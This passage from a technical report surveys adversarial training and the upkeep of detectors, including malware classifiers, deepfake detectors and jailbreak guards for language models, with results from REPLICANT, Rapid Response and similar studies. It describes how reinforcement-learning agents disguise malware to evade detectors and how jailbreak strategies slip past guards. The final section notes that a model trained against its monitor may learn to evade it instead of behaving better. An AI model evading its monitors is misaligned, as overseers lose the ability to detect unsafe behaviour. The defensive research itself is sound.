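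The second term of TRADES does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled inputs, which are usually plentiful. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version that labels these inputs with an ordinarily trained model and uses them in both terms.

### AdvProp: attacks as a way to raise accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, wanted to improve a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, rather than defend it against attacks. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because of batch normalisation.

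A batch normalisation layer takes each of a network's internal values, subtracts the average for the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. After training, it uses running averages of both. Suppose one internal value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an even mixture, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. A typical clean image then comes out at −0.7 instead of 0, which distorts the input to every later layer.

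AdvProp keeps separate statistics for the two kinds of image. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack them with PGD, running the network with an auxiliary set of normalisation layers.
3. Run the clean images through the main normalisation layers and calculate the loss.
4. Run the adversarial images through the auxiliary layers and calculate their loss with the original labels.
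5. Add the two losses and update the network. All other layers learn from both kinds of image.

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers. The table compares three ways of training EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier. All figures are percentages. The figure for corrupted images (blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded) is an error score, so lower is better.

| Test | Clean images only | Clean and adversarial, shared statistics | AdvProp |
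|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Corrupted images, error | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| Unusually hard photographs, accuracy | 37.7 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| Images with altered texture, accuracy | 21.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |

The 0.7-point gain on ImageNet is small, and adversarial training with shared statistics had already achieved nearly all of it. The separate statistics mattered more on the harder tests and for other networks. ResNet-50, an older design, lost 3.2 points of ImageNet accuracy when trained on the mixture with shared statistics and gained 0.4 with AdvProp.

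Xie and colleagues also found that the best attack strength depends on the size of the network. The smallest EfficientNet reached 77.6% accuracy with a very weak attack and 77.1% with one four times as strong, while the largest did slightly better with the stronger attack. Earlier researchers who found only losses in accuracy had used attacks four times as strong as the stronger of these two, on networks that handled the mixture of ordinary and adversarial images less well.

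This kind of gain doesn't make a detector secure. An attacked input isn't labelled as adversarial, so it passes through the main layers, which learned their statistics from clean images. It is also unclear how a text detector would use the method, because many text detectors are transformers, which normalise each input separately and have no batch statistics to keep apart. A developer could still give clean and adversarial inputs separate scaling parameters, which some later work on AdvProp suggests matters more than separating the statistics.

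### Counting the extra training

AdvProp makes seven passes through the network for every one in ordinary training: five to build the adversarial image, one to learn from it and one to learn from the original. Some of the gain might come from this additional training, which the comparison does not control for.

In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) compared standard training with AdvProp, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They ran standard training for 105 passes through the data and cut AdvProp to 15 so that both used the same amount of computation.

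| Training | Cost | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2 | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, full schedule | 7 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, 15 sweeps | 1 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 | 56.4 |

With equal compute, AdvProp was more than nine points worse than ordinary training. This is a harsh test, since 15 passes through the training data are few for any method on ImageNet. The opposite comparison would test whether ordinary training catches up when given seven times as many passes. A developer who claims that adversarial training improves a detector on ordinary inputs should run at least one of these comparisons, and should also give the baseline the same number of added examples and the same amount of tuning.

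Fast AdvProp reduces the computation needed for training by attacking only 20% of the images, using a single attack step, and reusing the gradient from that step to update the network. This still adds 20% to the computation, so the schedule drops from 105 sweeps through the training data to 87. Mei and colleagues also had to halve the weight of the attacked images, which pass through the network twice, and keep all the layers learning at the same speed. Without these two corrections, the gain on ImageNet disappeared.

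The remaining improvement is modest, at 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and none on ResNet-101. The improvement on corrupted images was more consistent, at two to three points. The same pattern appeared in object detection, where a network finds and labels objects within a picture. Average precision on COCO, a standard image collection, was 35.8% with and without Fast AdvProp, but it rose from 17.6% to 19.0% on corrupted versions of the images. Training on attacks seems to help more with degraded inputs than with ordinary ones.

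### Tests on detectors of unwanted content

Recent results on actual detectors are less encouraging. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) studies an attack that passes fake speech through one short audio filter, tuned so that a given detector classifies the speech as real. As a defence, Alavi trained the detector on filters that were updated to fool it. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real speech flagged as fake.

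| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Worst-case filters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set, attacked | 14.0 | 6.9 |
| Standard test set, no attack | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Telephone and internet calls | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Unfamiliar audio compression | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Real-world recordings | 11.0 | 14.8 |

Adversarial training halved errors under attack but raised errors on every test without an attack. On the standard test set, false alarms rose from about 5,000 to 26,000 per million genuine recordings. Much of the increase in errors without an attack seems to come from training on filtered speech of any kind, because training with random filters also raised those errors on all four tests.

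The most useful result came from a follow-up on how to choose the final detector. Developers usually save a version after each sweep and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data. Alavi instead tried choosing the version using fakes from speech generators not used in training, with both clean recordings and a short attack. The table gives error rates on fakes from generators used for neither training nor choosing the detector.

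| Training | Usual choice: attacked | Usual choice: clean | New choice: attacked | New choice: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.4 | 10.5 | 18.3 | 5.1 |
| Worst-case filters | 31.7 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 10.5 |

With the new rule, the ordinary detector was about as robust as the hardened one and made half as many errors on clean speech. The rule picked versions from the first or second sweep, which suggests that longer training had overfitted to the generators in the training set. Attacks were still useful here as a test for choosing between versions. The study had only three runs of each kind and used the same speech collection to choose versions and to report results, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

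Adversarial training also lowers accuracy in file scanning. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested it on Magika, a model in such a system. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99% with ordinary training, 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, and below 90% when it could change 15. The hardened model resisted small changes, but larger ones still succeeded. The researchers did not pursue the defence further, partly because even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of users.

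For machine-written text, the results are mixed. REACT, the few-example detector described earlier, was more accurate on ordinary text than the same network trained without an attacker. Two other adversarially trained detectors, GREATER and RADAR, averaged 87.2% and 85.4% accuracy across Duan and colleagues' four data sets and four training sizes, compared with 88.4% for plain RoBERTa. GREATER's results reverse the pattern that Tsipras and colleagues found. It was about 11 points less accurate than plain RoBERTa with 32 labelled examples, but one point more accurate with 256.

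Some of these differences could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues trained their unhardened filter for hidden instructions four times with different random seeds, and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Their lightest embedding-space hardening lowered that share by 8 points, which is not far outside this variation. The 12-point drop on AgentDyn, where the standard deviation was 2.1 points, is much harder to attribute to chance.

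*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) notes that few studies have tested adversarially trained deepfake detectors on unfamiliar data or on attacks built against a different detector.

### When a gain on ordinary inputs is plausible

When adversarial training improves performance on ordinary inputs, it probably does so by acting as a regulariser, which is anything in training that makes a model less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data. Several conditions make such an improvement more likely.

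A small data set contains more accidental patterns, so a regulariser has more to correct. But GREATER failed with 32 examples, so a small data set alone does not ensure that adversarial training helps. The attacks must also be good enough for the model to learn from, and the training must stay balanced between the classes. A large network can learn from clean and adversarial inputs together, while a small one may have to lose accuracy on one to gain it on the other. Weak attacks help because they keep the altered inputs close to real ones.

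The label also has to remain correct after a program is altered. AutoRobust's rules were meant to ensure this, and accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at about 99%.

A developer should also compare the attack with simpler regularisers. On EfficientNet-B7, AutoAugment, which applies ordinary changes such as rotating the image, raised accuracy by 0.5 points over basic training, AdvProp by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2. On the smallest EfficientNet, AutoAugment did better than AdvProp when each was used alone. Stopping training earlier, as in Alavi's follow-up, takes less computation than any of these.

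### Why a small clean loss can matter more than a large gain

Unwanted inputs are often rare, and then the false positive rate dominates everything else. Suppose a detector reads 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it raises

$$0.9 \times 100 = 90 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999 \text{ false alarms}$$

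Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 12 is real. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

Suppose attackers disguise 10 of the 100 harmful items. The original detector catches 90% of the undisguised ones and 10% of the disguised ones, 82 in all. A hardened version catches 80% of the disguised ones and does just as well on the rest, so it catches 89. But if its false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, it also raises 5,000 more false alarms, or about 700 for each extra item it catches. That could be worthwhile for a detector of weapons instructions, but clearly not for a spam filter.

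The developer could raise the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 1%. Suppose that the hardened detector then catches 80% of the undisguised items and 70% of the disguised ones. The total is 79, three fewer than before the hardening, even though detection of disguised items has risen from 10% to 70%. In general, if hardening loses *L* percentage points on undisguised items and gains *G* on disguised ones at the same false positive rate, it catches more overall only when the share of harmful items that are disguised exceeds

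$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Here that is 10/70, or about 14%. With a loss of 2 points instead of 10, it would be about 3%.

The share of inputs that are attacks rises once attackers learn that a disguise works, so a developer who decides against hardening a detector because attacks are rare today may have to reconsider quickly.

### Reducing the loss

The easiest setting to change is the share of adversarial examples in training. In Fast AdvProp, ImageNet accuracy was 76.2% with ordinary training, 76.5% with attacks on 11% or 20% of the images, 76.0% at 33% and 75.4% at 50%. Runs with more attacked images also made fewer passes over the training data, so the decline is not due to the mixture alone. A detector's developer might start at about one in ten and increase the share only while performance on clean data holds. Giving adversarial examples a lower weight in the loss, as REACT does, has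 a similar effect to reducing their share.

Another remedy is to add near-misses, which are harmless inputs that resemble the attacks, like the label-reversing edits in Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech data. Alavi built a version of this into the attack, with half of the filters meant to make fake speech pass as real and the other half meant to make real speech pass as fake. The training applied every filter to both kinds of speech, so the presence of a filter gave no clue to the label. The remedy was incomplete, since the error on clean speech still rose.

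After any adversarial training, the developer should set the detector's threshold again, because the training can shift all the scores. This takes a fresh sample of harmless inputs, which has to be large if the target false positive rate is low. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one false alarm, which is too few to set a threshold. Measuring the rate to within about 10% takes around 100 false alarms, and therefore around 100,000 harmless inputs. A new threshold can correct for a general shift in the scores, but it can't help if the detector now ranks some harmless inputs above harmful ones.

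A cascade, as in the later versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, can reduce false alarms much further. In the example above, suppose the first stage catches 95 of the 100 harmful items at a false positive rate of 1%. It then passes about 10,000 items to a larger, more thorough model. If that model flags 95% of the harmful items it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, the cascade produces about 90 true alarms and 500 false ones.

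The arithmetic assumes that the second stage can clear 95% of the harmless items that the first wrongly flagged. If the two stages make similar mistakes, it will clear fewer. A cascade also gives an attacker two chances, because an item that gets past either stage raises no alarm. Hardening only the first stage would leave the second as the easier target.

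## Keeping a hardened detector current

A detector's error rates can rise after release even if nobody changes it. *REPLICANT*, the Android malware study of August 2026, followed seven ordinary detectors over three years of new apps. Their average F1 score was 80.4% in the first month and 26.7% over the whole period. Attackers can also learn new ways to alter their programs. A developer has to keep up with both the new apps and the new alterations, and an update that helps with one can make the detector worse at handling the other.

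### Changing data and growing capabilities

Concept drift is change over time in a detector's data. *MADCAT* (Roh, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger. Drift can be fast. In the Windows malware used by *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026), 27% to 50% of each month's families (groups of related programs) had not appeared the month before.

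An attacker who gains a capability causes a different problem. Ordinary programs may look just as they did last month, but the attacker can now make a change that the developer did not train for. Mądry and colleagues' objective for adversarial training separates the two if its data and its capability set both carry a date *t*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_t} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

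Drift changes the data *D*ₜ, while a new capability enlarges the set *S*ₜ. Freshly labelled samples update the data but may not include any examples of the new capability. New attacks on old samples cover the capability but don't account for drift.

In practice, drift and evasion overlap, since malware authors change their programs both to add functions and to avoid detection, as Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. Drift also makes evasion easier. In *REPLICANT*, the attacker evaded detectors with 70.0% of the malware from their training year, 78.7% from the following year, and 89.4% and 95.4% from the two years after that. The detectors caught all of these programs before the attack, so drift had probably moved many of them closer to the detection threshold without yet causing a miss.

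### Noticing drift without labels

The most direct sign of drift is a fall in accuracy. To measure it, a developer needs correct labels, and for malware these take an expert's time or a run in a sandbox. Berruz Chungata and colleagues looked for drift in the unlabelled data instead. One of their methods uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that holds most of a batch of 50 programs. It then counts how many programs in the next batch fall outside that region and how many fall inside:

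$$r = \frac{n_{\text{outside}}}{n_{\text{inside}}}$$

If five of the first 50 programs lie outside, *r* is 0.11. If 15 of the next 50 do, *r* is 0.43. A developer who had set the limit for a change at 0.2 would then retrain the detector.

Researchers compared three policies for 20 pairs of Android malware families and four types of classifier: never retraining, retraining on every batch, and retraining only after the data changed. Retraining only after a change gave accuracy close to that of retraining on every batch and needed substantially fewer new models. The task was easier than detection because the classifiers told one malware family from another and never saw a harmless app. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test data, and they describe the resulting accuracies as upper bounds.

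Abrupt drift is the easiest kind to notice. Detecting gradual drift, or drift in which old patterns return, requires methods that also use earlier data. Evasion may not show up as drift at all, because a well-disguised program resembles harmless ones and need not fall outside the usual region of the data.

### Active learning and its blind spot

Once a developer knows that the data has changed, the next problem is which new samples to label. Active learning spends a limited labelling budget on the samples that should teach the detector most. A common rule takes those about which the detector is least certain. If it gives a sample a probability *p* of being malicious, one measure of uncertainty is

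$$u = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

An app with *p* = 0.52 has an uncertainty of 0.96 and goes to an analyst, while one with *p* = 0.03 has an uncertainty of 0.06 and does not. The active learning in *REPLICANT* chose 400 apps a month this way, roughly 9% of the apps in an average month.

The rule works well for new programs that fall between the familiar classes, but badly for well-disguised malware, which the detector may classify as harmless with high confidence. Analysts would then never see the malware, and the detector would never learn from it. If analysts also reviewed a few randomly chosen samples each month, they would have some chance of finding it.

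Roh and colleagues tried to keep a detector current without new labels. Their system hides some of the features of each new app and trains a network to fill them in, so the network keeps learning how current apps are built. A classifier trained on labelled apps from 2012 to 2014 then uses what the network has learned. The system did better on apps from 2015 to 2018 than a detector that was never updated. But in the main test, they used the true labels to balance the new data between malware and harmless apps. The gain was slightly smaller when they used an older detector's guesses instead. They did not test the system under attack.

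### REPLICANT's attacker

*REPLICANT* combines adversarial training with regular updates. Its attacker is an agent that uses reinforcement learning to learn how to disguise Android malware by adding pieces of code from harmless apps. The agent removes nothing from the program, so the malware still works. The researchers know in advance how each piece affects the detector's input.

The agent learns whether to submit the program to the detector or change it further, and which piece of code to add when it makes a change. It earns *H*, the maximum number of steps, for getting past the detector and loses 1 for each change and each failed submission, so it learns to succeed with few changes and few queries. It learns a general method for choosing changes, which also worked on detectors it had not practised on. Across 1,764 combinations of practice detector and target, it got 78.8% of malware past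 the target within 20 queries, although the target returned only "malicious" or "harmless". Disguises prepared on the practice detector and sent unchanged to the target succeeded 43.3% of the time.

For adversarial training, the researchers gave the agent full access to the detector, since a developer has that anyway, and rewarded every fall in the detector's score. They ran 15 rounds:

1. Train a new agent against the current detector.
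2. Collect every disguise that succeeds at any point in the agent's training, including its early and clumsy attempts.
3. Add these to the training data with the label "malicious" and retrain the detector.

When the agent received the same amount of training each round, it found far fewer new disguises after five rounds because the detector had become harder to beat. The researchers therefore doubled the agent's training every five rounds. A developer who sees few new attacks late in a similar programme should first suspect that the attacker has had too little training.

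The baseline was APG, an older attack that always adds whichever piece of code lowers the score most. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) across seven detectors.

| Attack in the test | Trained on REPLICANT's attacks | Trained on APG's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 62.4 |
| APG | 16.3 | 35.6 |

Detectors trained on the learning agent's attacks resisted APG better than detectors trained on APG itself. The researchers attribute this to the agent trying many pieces of code during training, while APG keeps choosing from a small group. Despite the averages of 9.9% and 16.3%, a detector called HCC still missed 51.2% of malware disguised by APG.

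Hardening reduced the average F1 score in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over three years, however, the hardened detectors averaged 29.5%, slightly higher than the ordinary detectors' 26.7%. The disguised programs may have acted as a regulariser, making the detectors rely less on details that soon went out of date.

### When the attacker's toolbox grows

In these tests, the attacker and defender could use the same pieces of code. The researchers then repeated the training with only half of the pieces and gave the attacker the rest in stages, each 10% of the full set.

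The agent's success rate was 8.7% with the original half and 91.3% with the full set, not far below its rate against a detector with no adversarial training. Against detectors trained on APG's attacks, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

The size of this loss is surprising because the attacker was still adding code from harmless apps and simply had more of it to choose from. The detector seems to have learned which features the known pieces of code could change, and kept relying on the others, rather than learning the general pattern of such additions. This is a serious limitation for a real detector, since anyone can collect more harmless apps.

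Training on as large a capability set as the developer can assemble delays the problem, but the developer still has to look for new capabilities and run new attacks when they appear.

### New labels can weaken old defences

The last experiment in *REPLICANT* asked what happens to a hardened detector when its developer updates it for drift. It measured ordinary performance by the area under time, which averages the monthly F1 scores *F*(1) to *F*(*N*):

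$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F(k)+F(k+1)}{2}$$

A detector that scores 80, 40 and 20 in three successive months has an AUT of 45. The table gives the AUT of the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the attack success rate (%) averaged over time in the same way.

| Detector | Ordinary performance | Success of attacker with full access | Success of attacker who sees only labels |
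|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial training, then no updates | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Active learning nearly doubled the detector's ordinary performance but left it almost as easy to evade as before. Adversarial training made it much harder to evade, without a similar gain in ordinary performance. When the researchers hardened a detector and then gave it ordinary monthly updates, it recovered most of the performance, but attack success rose from about 0% to about 20%.

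A likely reason is that the 400 new apps each month include current malware but no disguised malware. Features that an attacker can easily change are useful again on these apps, so training on them shifts weight back to those features. Similarly, the filter in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation began to rely on a spammer's old words again.

Robust active learning adds an attack to each update. After the analysts label the month's 400 apps, the developer uses the newly collected malware to train a new agent against the current detector. The developer then adds the successful disguises to the labelled apps, so the detector trains on the month's malware in both its ordinary and disguised forms. This kept almost all the benefit of active learning, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded.

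An attacker who kept learning would probably do much better than 0.6% against robust active learning, because the attackers in the table had finished learning before the updates began. Earlier in the same study, an agent trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for this fixed one. The 20% in the row above is more informative, since even an outdated attacker benefited from the ordinary updates. The test also left the attacker's set of code pieces unchanged, so it doesn't show whether monthly attacks would keep up with a growing set.

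The best ordinary performance in the table is an average F1 score of about 50, well below the detectors' score of 80 in their first month. Updating the detectors with 400 labels a month slowed the decline but did not stop it.

### Adapting to new data with a second network

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* examined adversarial domain adaptation, another way to handle drift. The name is misleading because the "adversary" is a network trained to tell old data from new, not to evade the detector.

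The detector in the study, AdvDA, has three parts. A feature network *g* turns each program into a list of numbers, a classifier *f* uses these to label the program malicious or harmless, and a discriminator *d* uses them to guess whether the program is old or new. With *X*ₒ and *X*ₙ for the old and new programs and *Y*ₒ and *Y*ₙ for their labels, training minimises

$$L\big(f(g(X_o)), Y_o\big) + \lambda_1 L\big(f(g(X_n)), Y_n\big) + \lambda_2\,\Omega$$

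$$\Omega = \max_d\Big[-L\big(d(g(X_o)), 0\big) - L\big(d(g(X_n)), 1\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms are the classification errors on old and new programs. The third, *Ω*, is close to 0 when the discriminator can separate old from new perfectly. When it can only guess, each loss is log 2 and *Ω* falls to about −1.39. The feature network therefore learns to produce similar features for old and new malware, which makes the many labels on old programs more useful for classifying new ones when new labels are scarce.

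The researchers used Windows malware from March to May 2024 as the old data. Each month from July to November, they added 500 labelled programs from that month, retrained the detector and tested it on the next month's data. Without an attack, AdvDA caught about 70% of the new malware.

### Hardening the adaptive detector

The study compared nine versions of the detector in each window. One had no defence, six were trained on PGD attacks, and two were trained on MalGuise, which edits real program files without breaking them. The defended versions differed in the strength of PGD and in whether the attacks altered only the new data or the old data as well.

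Against the weaker PGD attack, the undefended detector failed every time. Training on attacked versions of the new programs reduced the attack's success rate to 28.6%, and adding attacked versions of the old programs reduced it to 3.2%. The table shows results for a PGD attack four times as strong and for MalGuise. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

| Training attack | Strong PGD success | MalGuise success | Malware caught with no attack | Hours per monthly update |
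|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| Weak PGD, old and new data | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| Strong PGD, old and new data | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new data only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new data | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

The version that cut weak PGD's success rate to 3.2% still failed against strong PGD three times out of four. Protection did not carry over between PGD and MalGuise, so a detector can be updated for drift every month and still have no defence against a known attack that its developer did not harden it against.

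The impressive fall from 100% to 3.2% may also matter less than the fall from 12.9% to 5.1%. The detector reads each program as an image, and PGD can alter every pixel slightly. Few working programs, if any, would produce such an image. MalGuise's output consists of real programs, and its success rate against the undefended detector was low to begin with. (The same attack beat another detector, MalConv, over 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that AdvDA's image network ignores small local changes.)

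Attacking the old data with MalGuise lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the false positive rate. The researchers attribute this to MalGuise's changes being specific to each file, so what the detector learns from old files does not carry over. The training set may also have contributed, because the attacked files replaced the originals in both the old and the new data, which would have left the detector with little or no unaltered malware to learn from. Adding the attacked files while keeping the originals would have tested this, but none of the nine versions did so.

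The attack success rates in this study are probably underestimates for every version of the detector. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine caught, including the one that caught just 31%. That left between 54 and 541 programs per test, mostly the easiest to detect.

The option in the fourth row is the best choice for a developer who expects attacks like MalGuise. It takes about half an hour more per month than using no defence and catches nearly as much ordinary malware.

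### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Malware detectors usually have months of labelled samples to learn from, but a developer guarding a language model may have little time and only one or two examples of a new jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) proposes accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and concentrating on blocking each new kind soon after it appears.

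Their strongest method works as follows:

1. Monitoring finds a jailbreak that has succeeded.
2. A language model summarises its strategy, then imitates it for other forbidden requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The developer trains the guard, a detector that reads each prompt before the chatbot does, on the imitations and on ordinary prompts.
4. The developer resets the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many ordinary prompts as before.

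The test covered six jailbreak strategies and three chatbots. With one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average, and that of unseen variants fell by 93.6%. An unseen variant might use a different cipher or hide the request in a different kind of document.

Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the guard only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, the average attack success rate over familiar and unseen variants was 12%. With the full set of imitations, it was about 1.3%. The choice of language model used to write the imitations mattered less, with the strongest model reducing attack success by about 40% compared with the weakest.

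A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to block, also did well against familiar attacks. Its effectiveness dropped much more on unseen variants, presumably because a fixed pattern matches an attack's wording more than its strategy.

Every variant in the test still belonged to a strategy the guard had seen. The method offers no protection against an entirely new strategy until somebody notices it, and the experiment assumed that somebody would. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits harms that build up over many uses, but may be inadequate where a single answer could do great damage. Help with weapons, which Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to block, could be one such case.

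### From one-off repairs to continuous updates

Later systems have automated more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tries to detect new jailbreaks automatically by flagging prompts that look unlike its training data. In its tests, it flagged 96% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks and needed a median of two updates to block a new type completely, half as many as LlamaGuard, a widely used guard.

The study also measured forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. After the updates, *AdaptiveGuard* had an F1 score of 85% on its original kind of data, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard after the same procedure.

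*DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard continuously on examples from an attacker that develops new strategies, rather than waiting for attacks to appear in use. This is much like the alternating training used for detectors of machine-written text. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine sets of test cases, but this true positive rate does not measure false alarms.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such a system in use. They describe a guard sold by the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies, where several of them work. The system looks for two kinds of failure: known harms disguised in new ways, and harmful topics that the guard never learned about. Prompts on those topics may be worded quite ordinarily, so a search for strange-looking prompts would miss them.

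Staff collect new disguises from customers, red-teaming, research papers and security forums. To find new topics, the system turns each conversation *x* into an embedding *φ(x)* and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in \text{NN}_{10}(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big)$$

A conversation counts as novel if its score exceeds that of 99% of the training examples. Even if nothing had changed, about one conversation in 100 would count as novel, or 10,000 in a million. The system therefore groups similar conversations and sends staff only groups of 30 or more. Staff decide whether each group is a new harm, harmless drift or noise.

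Language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, from at least 30 examples of a confirmed threat. If the threat is a new disguise, the harmless examples use the same disguise. If it is a new topic, such as help with illegal gambling, the harmless examples are on the same topic and might discourage gambling. This stops the guard from judging a request by its style or topic alone. After checking the labels, the system runs the current guard on the new data and gives a larger share of the training set to the class that the guard gets wrong. For instance, if the guard blocks too many harmless requests on a new topic, the training set includes more of those requests.

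An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. These are the company's own figures, and it counted a threat as dealt with once the guard passed the company's test. Two months is also too short to tell whether attackers will find ways round each repair.

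### Choosing what sets off an update

A routine for updates should start with a record of why each one is happening, because drift and new capabilities call for different data.

| Sign | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on newly labelled ordinary samples | Drift | Label more recent samples and retrain |
| False alarms rise but misses do not | Drift in harmless inputs | Collect recent harmless inputs and reset the threshold |
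| Accuracy is steady, but confirmed evasions appear | New capability or technique | Reproduce the change and add it to the training attacks |
| No warning for a month | Possibly none, possibly undetected evasion | Label a random sample and train a new attacker against the detector |

The last row covers the confident mistakes that active learning misses. If staff check 300 randomly chosen inputs that the detector let through and find none harmful, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such inputs are harmful. This uses the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. That is weak assurance for rare harms, so the monthly attack in that row is more useful than the random check.

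Someone should confirm the label of each new sample before it enters the training data, partly to guard against data poisoning. The detector's own labels are not a safe substitute, because it has already classified any sample that evaded it as harmless.

### What to keep from earlier rounds

A developer should store the original files or texts, not just the features that the current detector computes from them, because the next detector may use different features. Each item needs its label, date and source. The developer should also store the attack programs and their capability sets in order to run fresh attacks on each new detector.

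Each update can then draw on four kinds of data:

- recent labelled samples, both harmful and harmless;
- a selection of older samples, so that the detector does not forget them;
- successful attacks from earlier rounds;
- new attacks against the current detector, made from recent harmful samples, with harmless near-copies where possible.

Attacked samples should supplement the original samples, not replace them. The right proportions will vary, and the only way to find them is to try a few and compare the results.

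### Regression tests and rollback

A regression test checks that an update has not broken something that worked before. It needs fixed sets of inputs that are never used in training: recent ordinary inputs, older ones, and one set for each known type of attack. The developer adjusts the old and updated detectors to the same false positive rate on recent harmless inputs, then compares them on each set separately, because an average could hide the return of an old weakness. The developer should also train a new attacker against the updated detector, since *REPLICANT* shows how much testing with a fixed attacker can understate the danger, and keep some kinds of attack for testing only.

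With many sets, some will get worse by chance. If there are 15 and each has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

provided that the results are independent. A rule that rejected every candidate with a single warning would block more than half of the sound ones. It is better to repeat a failed test on fresh inputs of the same type and reject the candidate only if it fails again.

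A candidate that passes can first run beside the old detector without blocking anything, so the developer can see its false alarms on live traffic before they affect users. The developer should decide in advance which results would reverse the release, such as a false positive rate of twice the target for a day. The old detector must remain available with its own threshold and preprocessing, because the old model has not been tested with a new threshold.

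A rollback also restores the weakness that the update was meant to fix, which attackers may already be exploiting. As a temporary measure, the developer can run the old and updated detectors together and flag anything that either one flags. If each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate will be between 0.5% and 1%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* proposes, but does not test, a similar combination of one detector trained on PGD and one trained on MalGuise. If running both detectors causes too many false alarms, the developer can instead use a narrow filter for the known attack, like the text patterns in *Rapid Response*, for a few days while repairing the update.

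## Training a model against the detector that watches it

The attackers described so far are outsiders, or models that a developer trains to imitate them. A developer can also train the monitored AI model to get lower scores from the detector that watches it, hoping that the model will misbehave less. The model's position is then similar to that of RADAR's paraphraser, which was rewarded for evading a detector, except that here the developer does not want evasion.

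### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *q* of its answers, and that its detector has a true positive rate *r* and a false positive rate *f*. The share of answers that the detector flags is

$$\text{flag rate} = q\,r + (1-q)\,f$$

With *q* = 40%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the detector flags 36.6% of answers. Suppose that after training it flags 4.6%. The model may now misbehave in only 4% of its answers, or it may still misbehave in 40% of them while the detector catches only a tenth of those cases. Training that rewards a low score rewards both outcomes equally, and a developer who sees only the score cannot tell them apart.

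OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model trained against its detector may behave better, or it may only become less monitorable.

### Training three models against probes

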